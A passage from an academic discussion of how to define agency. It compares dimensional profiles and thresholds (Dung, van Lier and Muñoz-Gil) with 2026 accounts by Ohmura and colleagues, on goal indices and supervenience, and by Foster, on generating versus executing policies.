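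- **Intentionality**: whether it can act for reasons.

A bacterium has a little of the first three dimensions and none of the last two. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with her eyes, scores highly on everything except efficacy. Dung doesn't assume that we can always rank two systems by overall agency, and in this case we seem to lose nothing by describing the dimensions separately.

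Other researchers choose their dimensions to suit their purposes. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who are interested in governing AI agents, use autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. In *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*, Ranisch and Salloch (2026) observe that calling a system "agentic" rather than "an agent" makes it easier to talk about degrees. Beaudoin and colleagues instead describe theories as more or less agentic.

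Dung's profile omits much of what the 2020 list covers. Two household robots could have the same five scores even if one had a single top-level motive and the other had twelve that kept interrupting one another. We could add dimensions for the number of motives and the limits on processing, but separate scores can still hide how properties interact. For example, the argument for perturbance depends on insistent motives, limited management processes and incomplete control occurring together, and more of one doesn't make up for the absence of another.

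A threshold can require such a combination, and is useful when someone must give a yes-or-no answer. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) proposes one for artificial agents. The system's actions and goals must always be influenced by a changing set of factors made up of its accessible history, its adaptive repertoire and its external environment. But two systems just on either side of any threshold may be nearly identical. The removal tests suggest a compromise, with generating and pursuing motives as the threshold and the other requirements as dimensions of the difficulties an agent can handle.

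### Definitions from 2026

*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi, 2026) distinguishes four levels: pursuing goals, switching between them, generating them, and *agent-determinism*, in which the agent itself initiates its acts. The 2020 list requires the first three but neither requires nor rules out the fourth.

Their mathematics concerns the fourth level. A high-level property *supervenes* on physical states if it can't change unless they do. Suppose a robot can measure the distances from its hand to a cup and to a pen. Both distances supervene on the positions of the objects, so neither can change until something moves. An index, *k*, specifies which distance the robot is trying to reduce. *k* can switch from the cup to the pen before anything moves, and a feedback mechanism then moves the hand. Ohmura and colleagues argue that such an index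 can follow its own laws, so a change at the higher level can precede and cause a physical change.

This gives a precise sense in which an agent's goal could start a movement. But in a real robot some physical part must store *k*, and if we include that part among the physical states, *k* seems to supervene on them after all. So whether *k* is independent may depend on which states we count as the base. Ohmura and colleagues also take the boundary between agent and environment as given, whereas Barandiaran and colleagues think that a theory of agency must explain it. They do share the designer's view that successfully predicting a system's behavior by attributing goals to it is different from explaining its mechanism.

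Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, defines agency in words as persistent, goal-directed computation that generates courses of action under bounded resources in an incompletely specified environment that includes humans. The main distinction is between *executing* a policy and *generating* one. A spacecraft executes a policy when it follows a mission plan with prepared branches for emergencies. An AI system generates one when it receives a goal in ordinary language and works out a new course of action, using tools nobody modelled for that task.

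Foster's distinction concerns how a system finds means to a goal and doesn't specify where the goal comes from. The definition also requires some features that were optional in the removal tests. Taken literally, it denies agency to a system with unlimited resources and to a rover that forms its own plans on a planet with no people. But Foster is mainly concerned with software that spends its users' money and reads other people's messages, and such software nearly always has limited resources and operates among people.
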